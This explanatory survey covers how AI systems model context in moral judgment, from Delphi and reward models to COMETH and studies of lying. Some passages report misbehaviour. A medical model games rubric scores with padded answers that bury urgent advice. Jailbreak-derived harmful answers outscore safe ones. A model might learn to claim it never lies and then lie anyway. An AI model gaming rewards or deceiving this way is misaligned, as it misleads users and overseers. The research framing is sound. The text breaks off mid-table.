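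One of the test cases comes from an argument by Judith Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die if you unplug yourself. Thomson thinks that if you may unplug yourself, a woman pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as acceptable, and killing for the same purpose as unacceptable. He then examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape such a burden, avoiding nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy.

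The network classified the killing as impermissible, as it had learned to do. But its 24 internal units represent each case as a point in 24-dimensional space, and this point lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a measure that accounts for how spread out each group is. Guarini interprets this to mean that Jill's motive and the burdens she avoided counted in her favour, but the killing outweighed them. Something similar might explain why a person who condemns abortion after rape can still find Thomson's comparison somewhat persuasive.

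Guarini thinks that contributory principles describe the network better than Dancy's holism does. Under these principles, each feature always counts in the same direction, but by an amount that can vary. This is awkward for Dancy, who had hoped that networks would show how to do without principles. But it is weak evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the cases and their labels. A network trained on cases in which lying sometimes makes an act better and sometimes worse might need a different description.

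The phrases also gave the network acts that were already partly interpreted, since "out of revenge" and "to defend the innocent" describe more than physical movements. A person who can recognise revenge already has much of the skill McDowell had in mind, and the network never had to acquire it.

### Delphi

Delphi, which researchers put online in 2021, let users describe almost any act in an ordinary sentence and gave a short verdict, such as "It's wrong". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained the system, a language model, on the moral judgments of American crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, and described it in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

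According to the Nautilus article *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, raters judged 92.1 percent of Delphi's answers correct, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model of the time. Delphi could also respond to acts that probably nobody had ever asked about, such as to "beat up an ocelot for toys", which it labeled wrong. But it labeled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

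The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes a stranger failure, found by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil. Delphi said that he should not kill one person to save another, but that he should kill one person to save 100. When he changed the number to 101, it said that he should not. Delphi could answer most questions as people would, but it had not learned that saving more lives never weakens the case for an act.

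Later general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no separate part that issues moral verdicts. Their developers train them on judgments of whole answers and on written guidance, and users can add facts, ask for an explanation or object to it. Delphi's odd answers and GPT-3's low score therefore don't show what current models can do.

### What a trained network can prove

A trained network is a finite list of numbers and a finite procedure for using them. If a network gave the right verdict on every possible case, a finite rule would cover all of morality, and the particularists who deny that such a rule exists would be wrong. No test could show that a network gets every case right, since any test covers a limited number of cases. But a network that does well on cases outside its training must have picked up some pattern, which gives some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

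This does not mean that anyone could state the pattern as a set of principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the term "surveyable standard" for a rule of limited length and complexity. The weights of a large language model are not surveyable. A printout of them would contain whatever the model had learned about lying, but a player could not learn from reading it whether she may lie about her fleet.

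McDowell could also accept that networks learn moral patterns. He thinks people who have the concept can see the pattern, and a network trained on millions of human judgments may have acquired the concept, or something like it. Refuting him would require a description of cruel acts that a person with no idea of cruelty could use to pick them out. Researchers might one day extract such a description from a network, but training the network does not by itself provide one.

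### The rules that developers publish

Companies that build AI assistants face this question in practice. A principle can serve as a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a guide, which helps people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A developer mainly needs guides, which can be useful even if they are incomplete and take judgment to follow.

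The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mostly on judgment. It acknowledges that clear rules make a system more predictable and violations easier to spot, and that they are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm in cases their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons capable of killing large numbers of people, for cases where a mistake would be so severe that predictability matters more than flexibility.

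Honesty comes close to being on that list. The constitution says that Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with. This rules out even white lies that many people consider harmless or kind, such as telling someone that you love a present you dislike. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that lies which seemed justified one at a time could destroy trust in everything it says, whereas a person's white lie affects one friendship. Another is that people will depend more on what AI systems tell them as the systems become more capable.

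The constitution allows for games and fiction by applying its honesty standard only to sincere assertions, meaning genuine first-person claims that something is true. Claude does not lie if it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, lists arguments it doesn't accept or plays a character. Fallis and Carson define lying in a similar way.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also prohibit models from misleading users, including with white lies. But a user can change this default with explicit instructions, unlike rules such as the ban on sexual content involving children, which hold whatever a user or developer says. A user who asks for a role-play or a one-sided speech has therefore permitted statements that would otherwise mislead. In Horty's terms, the request works like PACT, the default that excludes the reason against lying once the players have agreed to allow it.

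Neither approach needs a list of every game and every kind of fiction. Both depend on the model to recognise when someone is speaking sincerely, or what a user has agreed to, so even a firm rule against lying includes something the model has to learn. Writing the rule down still helps because users can read it in advance and object if the model breaks it. They can't do either with a pattern stored in the model's weights, which might produce something as odd as Delphi's answer about the 101 lives.

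The ban on white lies makes an assistant more predictable, but it also forbids lies that may be kind. A dying woman might ask whether her son has arrived safely when he has just been in an accident. Many people would lie to her, and some would think it cruel not to. An assistant that follows the rule can comfort her or avoid the question, but it can't tell her that he is fine. Developers have a reasonable case for accepting this, since an assistant often knows little about the person it is talking to, and a user who knows that it makes exceptions can't tell whether it is making one for her. The case is weaker for a human friend who knows the dying woman well and can take responsibility for the choice.

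Deciding whether to lie to the murderer at the door is easier for an assistant than for Kant's householder, because an assistant can nearly always decline to answer. It therefore loses little by following a strict rule of honesty in its own statements.

Requests to write something for another person to read are harder. If a user asks for a letter assuring a car buyer that a failing gearbox is sound, the assistant is not making a sincere assertion of its own by writing it. The constitution treats such requests as a matter of harm to others, which requires judgment. That seems right, because a rule against writing anything false would also stop the assistant from helping with a deceptive move in Diplomacy, while a rule allowing anything the user requests would let it help cheat the buyer. But in two of the three running cases, the rule about the assistant's own honesty therefore settles very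 little, and the result depends on what the assistant has learned about games and sales.

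## How reward and preference models can represent the setting

Developers usually use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to teach an assistant which answers are good. Raters choose between two answers to the same request, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that score well. A rater can, without contradiction, prefer bluffing in the game Diplomacy and honesty about a gearbox. Whether a reward model can learn both preferences depends on what information it receives and how it combines that information.

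### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap brings it closer to 0 or 100%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If there are only two answers and plenty of comparisons, the best-fitting gap follows directly from the share *p* of raters who chose *a*:

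r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters compare a bluff with a candid answer, and they prefer the bluff 90% of the time in games but only 5% of the time in ordinary conversation. Also suppose that 30% of the comparisons come from games.

| Setting | Share of comparisons | Raters who prefer the bluff | Score gap, bluff minus candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 30% | 90% | +2.20 |
| Ordinary talk | 70% | 5% | −2.94 |
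| Not recorded | 100% | 30.5% | −0.82 |

The last row pools the choices, so raters prefer the bluff in 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5% of comparisons, which gives a gap of −0.82. This gap is wrong in games, where it makes candour score higher. It is too weak in ordinary talk, where it implies that 30.5% of raters would prefer the bluff, when only 5% do. Collecting more comparisons in the same mix would only make the estimate of −0.82 more precise. If games supplied more than about 53% of the comparisons, the gap would turn positive, and the assistant would learn from the Diplomacy comparisons to bluff car buyers too.

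A reward model built from a language model reads the whole request, which often mentions the setting. But raters may know or assume something that the text leaves out. For example, a request for a message telling Tom that the fleet will stay in port might come from a Diplomacy player or from a shipping company.

### Votes from unrecorded settings

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as the setting, the rater's identity or the standard the rater applied. The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score,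 so real systems will match this result only roughly.

The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each option by its pairwise wins across all voters. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. If green had not been an option, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. The same would happen if the five voters were five settings, so whether a bluff outscores a candid answer can depend on which third answer the raters saw. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that near-copies of an option can also change the winner.

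The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few need the information badly. The majority's preference prevails, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Similarly, a comparison in which a white lie makes a letter a little nicer counts as much as one in which a lie costs a buyer her savings.

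If hidden context affects every answer in much the same way, the ranking does match the average benefit to users. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover that average from comparisons alone in every case, because a choice does not record how strongly the rater felt. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits the damage by assuming that each rater's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a sharpness β. The best answer's average utility is then at most

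(β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

times that of the Borda winner. This is about 1.7 when β is 2 and 6.4 when β is 5. Sharper choices make the bound worse because a rater who always picks the better answer never reveals how much better it is. One proposal, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), is to record how long raters take to choose as well, presumably because people decide faster when the difference is large.

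Developers could also change the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley-Terry training objective makes the scores agree with majority preferences. This would help with the colours but not with the bluff, because any rule that produces a single ranking has to put the bluff and the candid answer in the same order in games and in ordinary talk.

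Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects the answer's value. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They also collected harmful answers that people had obtained with jailbreaks (trick prompts). An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of these cases. A model that used ranges, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so in 13% and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

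Judging an act by the lowest score in its range makes sense if the unknown fact might be dangerous. But the range for a bluff would also be wide, because raters score bluffing highly in games and poorly elsewhere. A cautious system would therefore avoid bluffing even in a game of Diplomacy, unless someone told it the setting.

### The setting as an input

The obvious remedy is to score an answer together with its setting, writing r(s, a) for the score of answer *a* in setting *s*. As with the additive scores for the sale and the game, a separate amount for the setting would not help, because both answers in a comparison would receive it and the gap would still be −0.82. The model needs an interaction, here an amount that applies only to bluffs in games:

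gap = −2.94 + 5.14 × (game)

This gives scores of −2.94 in ordinary talk and +2.20 in games. It works as long as somebody has chosen the right inputs. A model that records only whether people are playing a game will recommend lying to a newcomer who thinks promises made in the game are binding. Adding the newcomer's belief and other such facts soon makes the table of scores too large to fill, since ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. A neural network can avoid storing every score by estimating the missing ones from similar cases, but the accuracy of its score in a rare setting then depends on how well it measures similarity.

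### Conditional preference networks

An older method, the conditional preference network, uses rankings instead of numbers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed it in *CP-nets* (2004) for people who can say which of two things they prefer but not by how much. Each variable in the network has a small table that ranks its possible values, and the ranking may depend on other variables. Every ranking holds only when everything else is equal.

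Their simplest example has two variables, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These preferences are enough to rank all four dinners:

fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white

The preference about wine reverses when the soup changes. Anyone can read the tables and object to them. It seems easy to replace the soup with the setting and the wine with what the speaker says, so that a bluff ranks above candour in a game but below it in a sale.

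But the network must also rank the two settings, as if the speaker were choosing between a game and a sale. Ranking them as equally good leads to a contradiction. A bluff in the game would be as good as a bluff in the sale, and candour in the game as good as candour in the sale. Since a bluff is better than candour in the game but worse in the sale, it would have to be both better and worse than candour. Boutilier and colleagues point out this problem using two unnamed variables, and suggest merging them into one or letting each depend on the other.

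In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) represent the scenario with variables that carry no preference of their own, and their network never compares outcomes from different scenarios. They built the network from 301 people's answers about when someone may jump a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. It links the place and the person's reason to estimates of the effects, such as how much worse off the people waiting would be, and links those estimates to a verdict. They also had to link the airport directly to the verdict, because people judged queue-jumping there differently.

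A network of this kind can represent the sale and the game, but the killer at the door is harder. The network might record that honesty is better than lying, and that saving the victim is better than losing her, each with everything else equal. If neither ranking depends on the other variable, the network doesn't determine whether to lie to save her. Unless it also records how strong each preference is, it can express Ross's idea that one duty is more pressing than another only by ranking whole outcomes. Somebody also has to decide which variables affect which, so the network only stores that person's understanding of the setting.

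### Inferring the context first

Context-aware preference models divide the work between two steps. The model first identifies the context, either from a description or by guessing, and then compares the answers within it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show that the total error is never more than the sum of two parts. If *c* is the true context, *ĉ* the model's guess, Δ the true score gap and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it, then:

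error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first part is the error the model would make even if it knew the context, and the second is the difference made by guessing the context wrong. Suppose a model has learned both gaps for the bluff perfectly but mistakes a car sale for a game. The first part is zero and the second is 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14. The model that ignored the setting, with its single gap of −0.82, was off by 2.12 in ordinary talk. Representing the setting therefore increases the error when the model confidently guesses wrong. Averaging the gaps according to how likely each setting is would reduce that error.

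To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate pairs of answers whose order reverses with the context. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins is better for a student in a nutrition class, and an essay about sales is better for a student entering a business competition. Without any context, every model scored about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when the context was a short criterion naming what mattered, and 75% of the time when it was a description of the user's situation. A much smaller model that they trained on such pairs reached 98% with criteria and 96% with descriptions, but GPT-4 Turbo had generated those test cases too.

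The gap between 90% and 75% is important for morality because real situations do not come with a statement of what matters in them. The model has to infer the players' agreement from a description of the Diplomacy evening, whereas a criterion would mention it directly.

Some models also ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told the models they were playing a game of nonsense and should give random ratings, which should match the usual preferences half the time. Prometheus-2, a model built to apply stated criteria, still matched the usual preferences 88% of the time on one dataset, while GPT-4 Turbo matched them 49% of the time.

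Later studies have found subtler failures. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models a profile of a user's values and tastes and asked which of two answers the user would prefer. With only the relevant parts of the profile, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. With the full profile, including about 200 statements about values, none reached 75%. The first figure is partly a result of the design, since Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with the relevant parts. The drop is still striking, because the full profile contained everything the models needed and they could not pick it out.

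A model can also infer the context from a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile from 32 of a user's choices, which raised their own model's accuracy from 53% to 76%, compared with 80% using the true profile. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that reward models given the choices directly often misuse them. They swapped the labels, so that every answer the user had chosen appeared as rejected and vice versa. This should have reversed many of the models' predictions, but 86% of the previously correct ones stayed the same. The models did get some use from the earlier choices, since they did far worse in training without them, but they seem to have picked up what the user asked about rather than what the user liked. Such a model could infer from someone's history that she plays Diplomacy but not that she approves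 of bluffing in the game.

Wang and colleagues propose using a user's choices to adjust a small part of the model's weights. Each adjustment adds a term for the answer the user chose and subtracts one for the answer the user rejected, so swapping the two labels reverses the adjustment. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

Examples are also a problem when they come from more than one setting. The method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) assumes that all the examples share one criterion. A user's history that mixed car sales with board games would break this assumption, and the setting would again be hidden from the model.

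### Criteria written for each request

Another approach is to write a separate rubric for each request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and scientific questions, usually with a good answer to consult. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers tried two ways of turning these criteria into a reward. In one, a second model checked an answer against each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. In the other, the second model read the whole list and gave the answer one overall rating.

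Each list applies to one request, so a criterion can count differently from one request to another. The rubric for the Diplomacy message could reward a convincing assurance, and the rubric for a car advertisement could require the truth about the gearbox. In the experiments, the overall rating worked better than the weighted share. Training with it beat training with ratings from a judge that had no criteria by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A single generic list for all questions did worse because it missed what particular questions needed. Rubrics that the model wrote without seeing a good answer also did worse. The knowledge of what matters in a case comes from whoever writes the list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that even the wording and format of criteria can change the scores.

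Most systems of this kind still add up the points within each list, and an assistant can learn to exploit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small medical model whose score on its rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training. Its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote to check whether an answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to write very long answers full of easy points. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

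The same could happen with a car advertisement. Using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues chose, suppose that honesty about the gearbox is essential (1.0), the mileage and the price are important (0.7 each), and politeness is optional (0.3). Compare a polite advertisement that lies about the gearbox with a curt one that is honest but forgets the price:

| Advertisement | Points added up | Points by group |
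|---|---|---|
| Lies about the gearbox, gives everything else | 1.7 of 2.7 | 1.0 of 2.7 |
| Honest, gives the mileage, curt and without a price | 1.7 of 2.7 | 1.7 of 2.7 |

The two answers tie when their points are added up. In the last column, the gearbox and the mileage form one group, the price and politeness form another, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of that group's criteria. The answer that lies then gets no points for the mileage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recommends this kind of grouping, with a clause in each group that cancels its points if the answer makes a serious mistake. With this method, the medical model's score on the doctors' criteria rose to 36.8, and its rubric score rose to 35.0. That is better than adding up the points, but still well below the 54.1 it had before any of this training.

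### COMETH

The methods so far need someone to describe the contexts or supply the criteria. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to discover the contexts from people's judgments. Their system, COMETH, uses 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for personal gain, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. They asked 101 people, mostly from Spain and France, to respond to 50 scenarios each with blame, support or neither. About 17 people judged each scenario.

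COMETH works in three stages. A language model first reduces each scenario to its main act, and the system groups scenarios with similar acts. Next, within each act, the system sorts scenarios into contexts according to how people judged them. It takes the scenarios one at a time and measures how far the judgments *p* differ from the average judgments *q* of each existing context:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

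A scenario joins the context with the smallest D if that D is below 0.12, and otherwise it starts a new context. The system also merges contexts that become too similar. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 18% of people blamed the farmer, 59% supported him and 24% did neither. The scenario joined a context that averages 8% blame, 59% support and 33% neither, which gives a D of about 0.06.

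A new scenario has no judgments to place it in a context, so the third stage looks for features that identify each context. A language model proposes short descriptions without moral words, such as "late at night" or "explicit consent only", and marks which scenarios have them. The system learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a scenario to a context, and predicts the most common judgment there. Anyone can inspect the weights. For euthanasia, for example, explicit consent makes the system more likely to choose a context in which most people approve. Errors in the features make the weights less reliable, though. The language model marked the farmer's scenario as having an armed attacker, but the scenario mentions only a stranger walking.

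COMETH matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time. The same language models matched it only about 30% of the time when Morlat and colleagues simply asked them for a verdict. The comparison favours COMETH, which had learned from the participants' judgments while the prompted models had not. The models were also small or open ones, namely Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 80B, and Llama often failed to give any of the three permitted answers. The results therefore say little about the strongest current assistants. Qwen always gave a permitted answer, so its results make the fairest comparison:

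| Act | Qwen asked directly | Qwen within COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Lying for personal gain | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH was much better on killing and stealing but worse on both kinds of lie, where it did about as well as random guessing among three answers. Knowing which context a lie belonged to would have predicted the majority's judgment for 92% of the lies for personal gain and 78% of the supportive ones, but COMETH failed to work out the context from the features. Even with the features that Morlat and colleagues had used to construct the scenarios, it predicted only 20% and 32% correctly. Perhaps what people care about in a lie, such as whether the hearer relied on it, is hard to put into a phrase of two to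 five words. With only 17 judges for each scenario, some of the majorities may also have been due to chance.

Sorting scenarios by judgment also records how people judge them but not why. One of COMETH's contexts for stealing contains both a father who steals food for his starving children and a soldier who takes rations from an enemy camp to feed his platoon. People may think that the father's theft is still bad but that hunger outweighs it, and that the ordinary rule against stealing does not apply to enemy supplies in war. If so, they would condemn the father's theft if nobody were hungry, but still accept the soldier's. A bluff in Diplomacy and the lie to the killer could likewise end up in one context even if people accept them for different reasons.

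### What a model needs in order to tell the cases apart

A model cannot learn to respond to a fact that its training data leave out, so the data must record the setting in enough detail. Developers sometimes add the missing fact themselves, for instance by training a model with an instruction that permits an act it should otherwise avoid.

The setting must also be able to change how much the act counts and whether it counts for or against. Interaction terms, conditional tables and separate rubrics all allow this, and a large neural network can do so even if no one planned for it.

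Inferring the setting in a new case is harder. COMETH had sensible contexts for lies but could not match a lie to the right one, and the models that Ghate and colleagues tested failed to use the relevant lines of a profile even though they had all of it. Sometimes the setting is not in the text. An assistant that receives the request about Tom's fleet can ask what the message is for, but a person who wants to cheat a shipping company has good reason to say it is for a game.

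## Whether people and language models respond to the right features of context

Someone who accepts the lie about the fleet should reconsider on learning that the rival has never played Diplomacy and believes promises count, but not because the message uses "harbour" instead of "port". A good judge changes a verdict when a morally relevant fact changes, not when only the wording does. A system can easily meet one of these requirements without the other. If it condemned every lie, wording would never affect its verdicts, but it would wrongly condemn lies that are acceptable in the game. A system can also be consistent across wordings and still often be wrong. When Morlat and colleagues asked Qwen 80B directly for its verdicts, it matched people's judgments about equally poorly with each of five prompts.

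### When people accept a lie

Emma Levine, a psychologist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business (not the Levine who studied queue-jumping with Awad), has tested which facts make people accept a lie. In one experiment, as the school describes it, a manager has a list of employees to lay off within a month, and one of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When Levine added that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% did.

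Levine attributes the difference to what she calls unnecessary harm. The truth does unnecessary harm if it hurts someone who can't learn from it or do anything about it. In the Hidden Brain podcast episode *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine said that about 75% of her participants justify deception this way. One participant would want friends to tell her honestly whether she looked all right if she asked at home, where she could still change, but to lie if she asked at a bar.

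People often excuse their own lies more readily than the people they deceive do, so Levine asked some participants to imagine telling a lie, others to imagine hearing it, and others to judge it from outside. A majority of each group accepted lies when the truth would do considerable immediate harm and had little long-term value. *Community standards of deception*, which reports these experiments, identifies eight rules that most people follow and recognise once someone states them. People tend to accept lies to someone who is fragile, dying or likely to be confused by the truth, and lies that help someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. They also tend to accept lies about things that are trivial, subjective or beyond the hearer's control.

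Unnecessary harm accounts for the sale, because the buyer can use the truth about the gearbox to avoid buying the car. It doesn't account for the other two cases, because the rival could use the truth about the fleet to defend himself and the killer could use the truth about his victim. Levine's theory is mostly about lies told for the hearer's sake, and the lies to the rival and the killer are not told for that reason.

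Her results also do not show that the participants were right. An employee who knew she was losing her job might book a cheaper honeymoon, so the truth would still be of some use to her even on the eve of her wedding. Nearly half of the participants still thought the manager should not lie.

Approving of a lie is also different from trusting the liar. Levine reported in *Are liars ethical?* that people who lied to benefit others seemed more moral than people who told the truth. Her first study compared altruistic lies with selfish truths, so participants may have just disliked selfishness. A later study used a game with an element of chance to separate the effects of deception, intentions and outcomes. But Levine also says that people who are told even a helpful lie are less likely to believe what the liar says in future, although they may trust the liar's goodwill more. *Unconditional Honesty*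 (2023) similarly notes that people accept particular lies that prevent harm, yet endorse honesty as a policy to follow at all times.

### Changing one detail of a dilemma

Early tests measured whether language models could recognise exceptions to rules at all. In 2022, Jin and colleagues published MoralExceptQA, a set of cases in which people might allow an exception to a rule, such as the rule against jumping a queue. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) cite it as evidence that models failed to apply rules flexibly in new situations. But nearly all the models they tested changed their answers when the circumstances changed, so the open question is which changes affect a model's answers, and by how much.

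Sauter and Schirmer built Contextual MoralChoice from an existing collection of 680 dilemmas, each of which offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The language model GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer checked the variations by hand and kept 302 dilemmas.

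| Variation | What it does | Example wording | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | States the benefit of breaking the rule | "to prevent greater loss of life" | 269 |
| Emotional | Describes the suffering vividly | "terrified screams" | 138 |
| Relational | Replaces strangers with people close to the chooser | "your family" instead of "hostages" | 178 |

They measured the effect of a variation by the contextual preference shift:

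shift = P(break the rule, given the variation) − P(break the rule, given the original)

Each probability comes from asking a model the same question 60 times, ten times for each combination of three phrasings and two option orders. If a model chose to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the original scenario and in 24 of 60 when the hostages were its family, the shift would be 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

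The study covered 22 models, ranging from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 mostly followed the rules, and newer models tended to be stricter than older ones. The variations made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stating the benefit had the largest effect and changing the relationship had the smallest, though some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to emotion and relationships. Newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek were more sensitive to the variations than their predecessors, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive.

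Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule with a variation against its probability without one, and fitted a straight line. The slope was close to 1 for all three variations, which means that strict and lenient models shifted by about the same amount. For example, a variation might raise one model's probability from 20% to 30% and another's from 40% to 50%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that rarely breaks rules in a standard test will follow them as reliably when a user adds a sad story.

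All three variations push toward breaking the rule, however, so a model that became more willing to break rules whenever a dilemma got longer or more dramatic would also have produced positive shifts. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant changes for comparison, so their results don't show whether the models' answers shifted for good reasons.

A model may also miss the reason that matters. *TactfulToM* (2025) tested whether models understood white lies. The models were good at spotting a lie that contradicted something in the conversation, but poor at inferring one from the speaker's motives. They also did much worse at explaining the motive in their own words than at picking it from a list. Newer models may do better, but a model with this weakness would have trouble applying Levine's standards. It might recognise that a friend lied about a bad haircut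 but fail to identify whom the lie was meant to protect.

### Whether models should move when people do

Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. People also moved towards breaking the rule, most when the relationship changed (0.122), less for vivid emotion (0.105) and least for stated consequences (0.083). The models' average order was the reverse. The gaps between these figures are small for a survey of this size. If the versions were evenly divided, no more than about 33 people judged each one.

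Sauter and Schirmer also looked at whether models' and people's judgments shifted on the same dilemmas. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%. But OpenHermes's shifts matched people's better for consequences and for emotion, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, where 1 would mean that ranking the dilemmas by shift gave exactly the same order. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreeing with people's verdicts and shifting as people do are largely separate. That may be right, but with 20 dilemmas a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. Only three of the 18 correlations they list are higher, even though they list only the best-matching model from each provider.

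It is unclear whether a model should match people's shifts. Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same in each variation. Someone who has read that killing the leader is the only way to save the hostages learns little from hearing that it would prevent greater loss of life, and could have guessed that the hostages were frightened. An ideal judge who had understood the original might therefore hardly change their judgment in response to either variation. People do change theirs. They may not have thought hard enough about the hostages before, in which case the vivid description corrects a mistake, or the description may distort their judgment. Researchers could test this by describing the gang leader's terror just as vividly. If people then shift back, although they already knew that he didn't want to die, they are probably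 responding to how vivid the prose is.

The relational variation changes a fact, and whether that fact should matter depends on who is choosing. Many people think a parent may smuggle illegal medicine for her own child even if she would not do so for a stranger. A judge who treated smugglers more leniently because one of them was his nephew would be corrupt. Sauter and Schirmer similarly suggest that an AI system used in law might need to ignore relationships and emotions, while a personal assistant might need to respond to them.

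People also disagree in ways that depend on their role. Levine told Hidden Brain about her studies of doctors and patients discussing an uncertain but probably bad prognosis. Both groups thought honesty was the most ethical response, but doctors thought saying nothing was better than giving false hope, and patients thought the opposite. An assistant that avoids a dying woman's question about her son rather than lie to her is doing what the doctors would prefer.

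Levine also had each participant judge one of two people who told the same lie. One had said beforehand that lying is always wrong, and the other that it is sometimes wrong. On average, participants thought the first was more moral and were more willing to trust them, even when they themselves believed that lying is sometimes ethical. Levine suspects that people worry that someone who admits to exceptions may make too many. A model trained on such reactions could learn to claim that it never lies and then lie anyway.

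### Order, length and the user's opinion

Models can be very sensitive to how a question is presented. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which superficial formatting changes could reverse up to 98% of a model's moral judgments. Averaging over phrasings and orders, as Sauter and Schirmer did, keeps this sensitivity from biasing the results but also hides it. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% and look undecided, even though it would give a confident answer to a user who asked once.

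Tennant and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity in whole conversations. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, each with one argument for an action and one against. A simulated user asked for advice and raised both arguments. They varied the order of the arguments, whether the arguments came in one message or two, whether the user stated an opinion (three versions), and what else the user brought up (five kinds of material). Testing every combination on four models produced 48,000 conversations. Another language model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), and its ratings matched human raters' exactly 86% of the time.

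The four models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. None met every standard.

| What changed | Should the advice change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked about the weather | No | It stayed the same |
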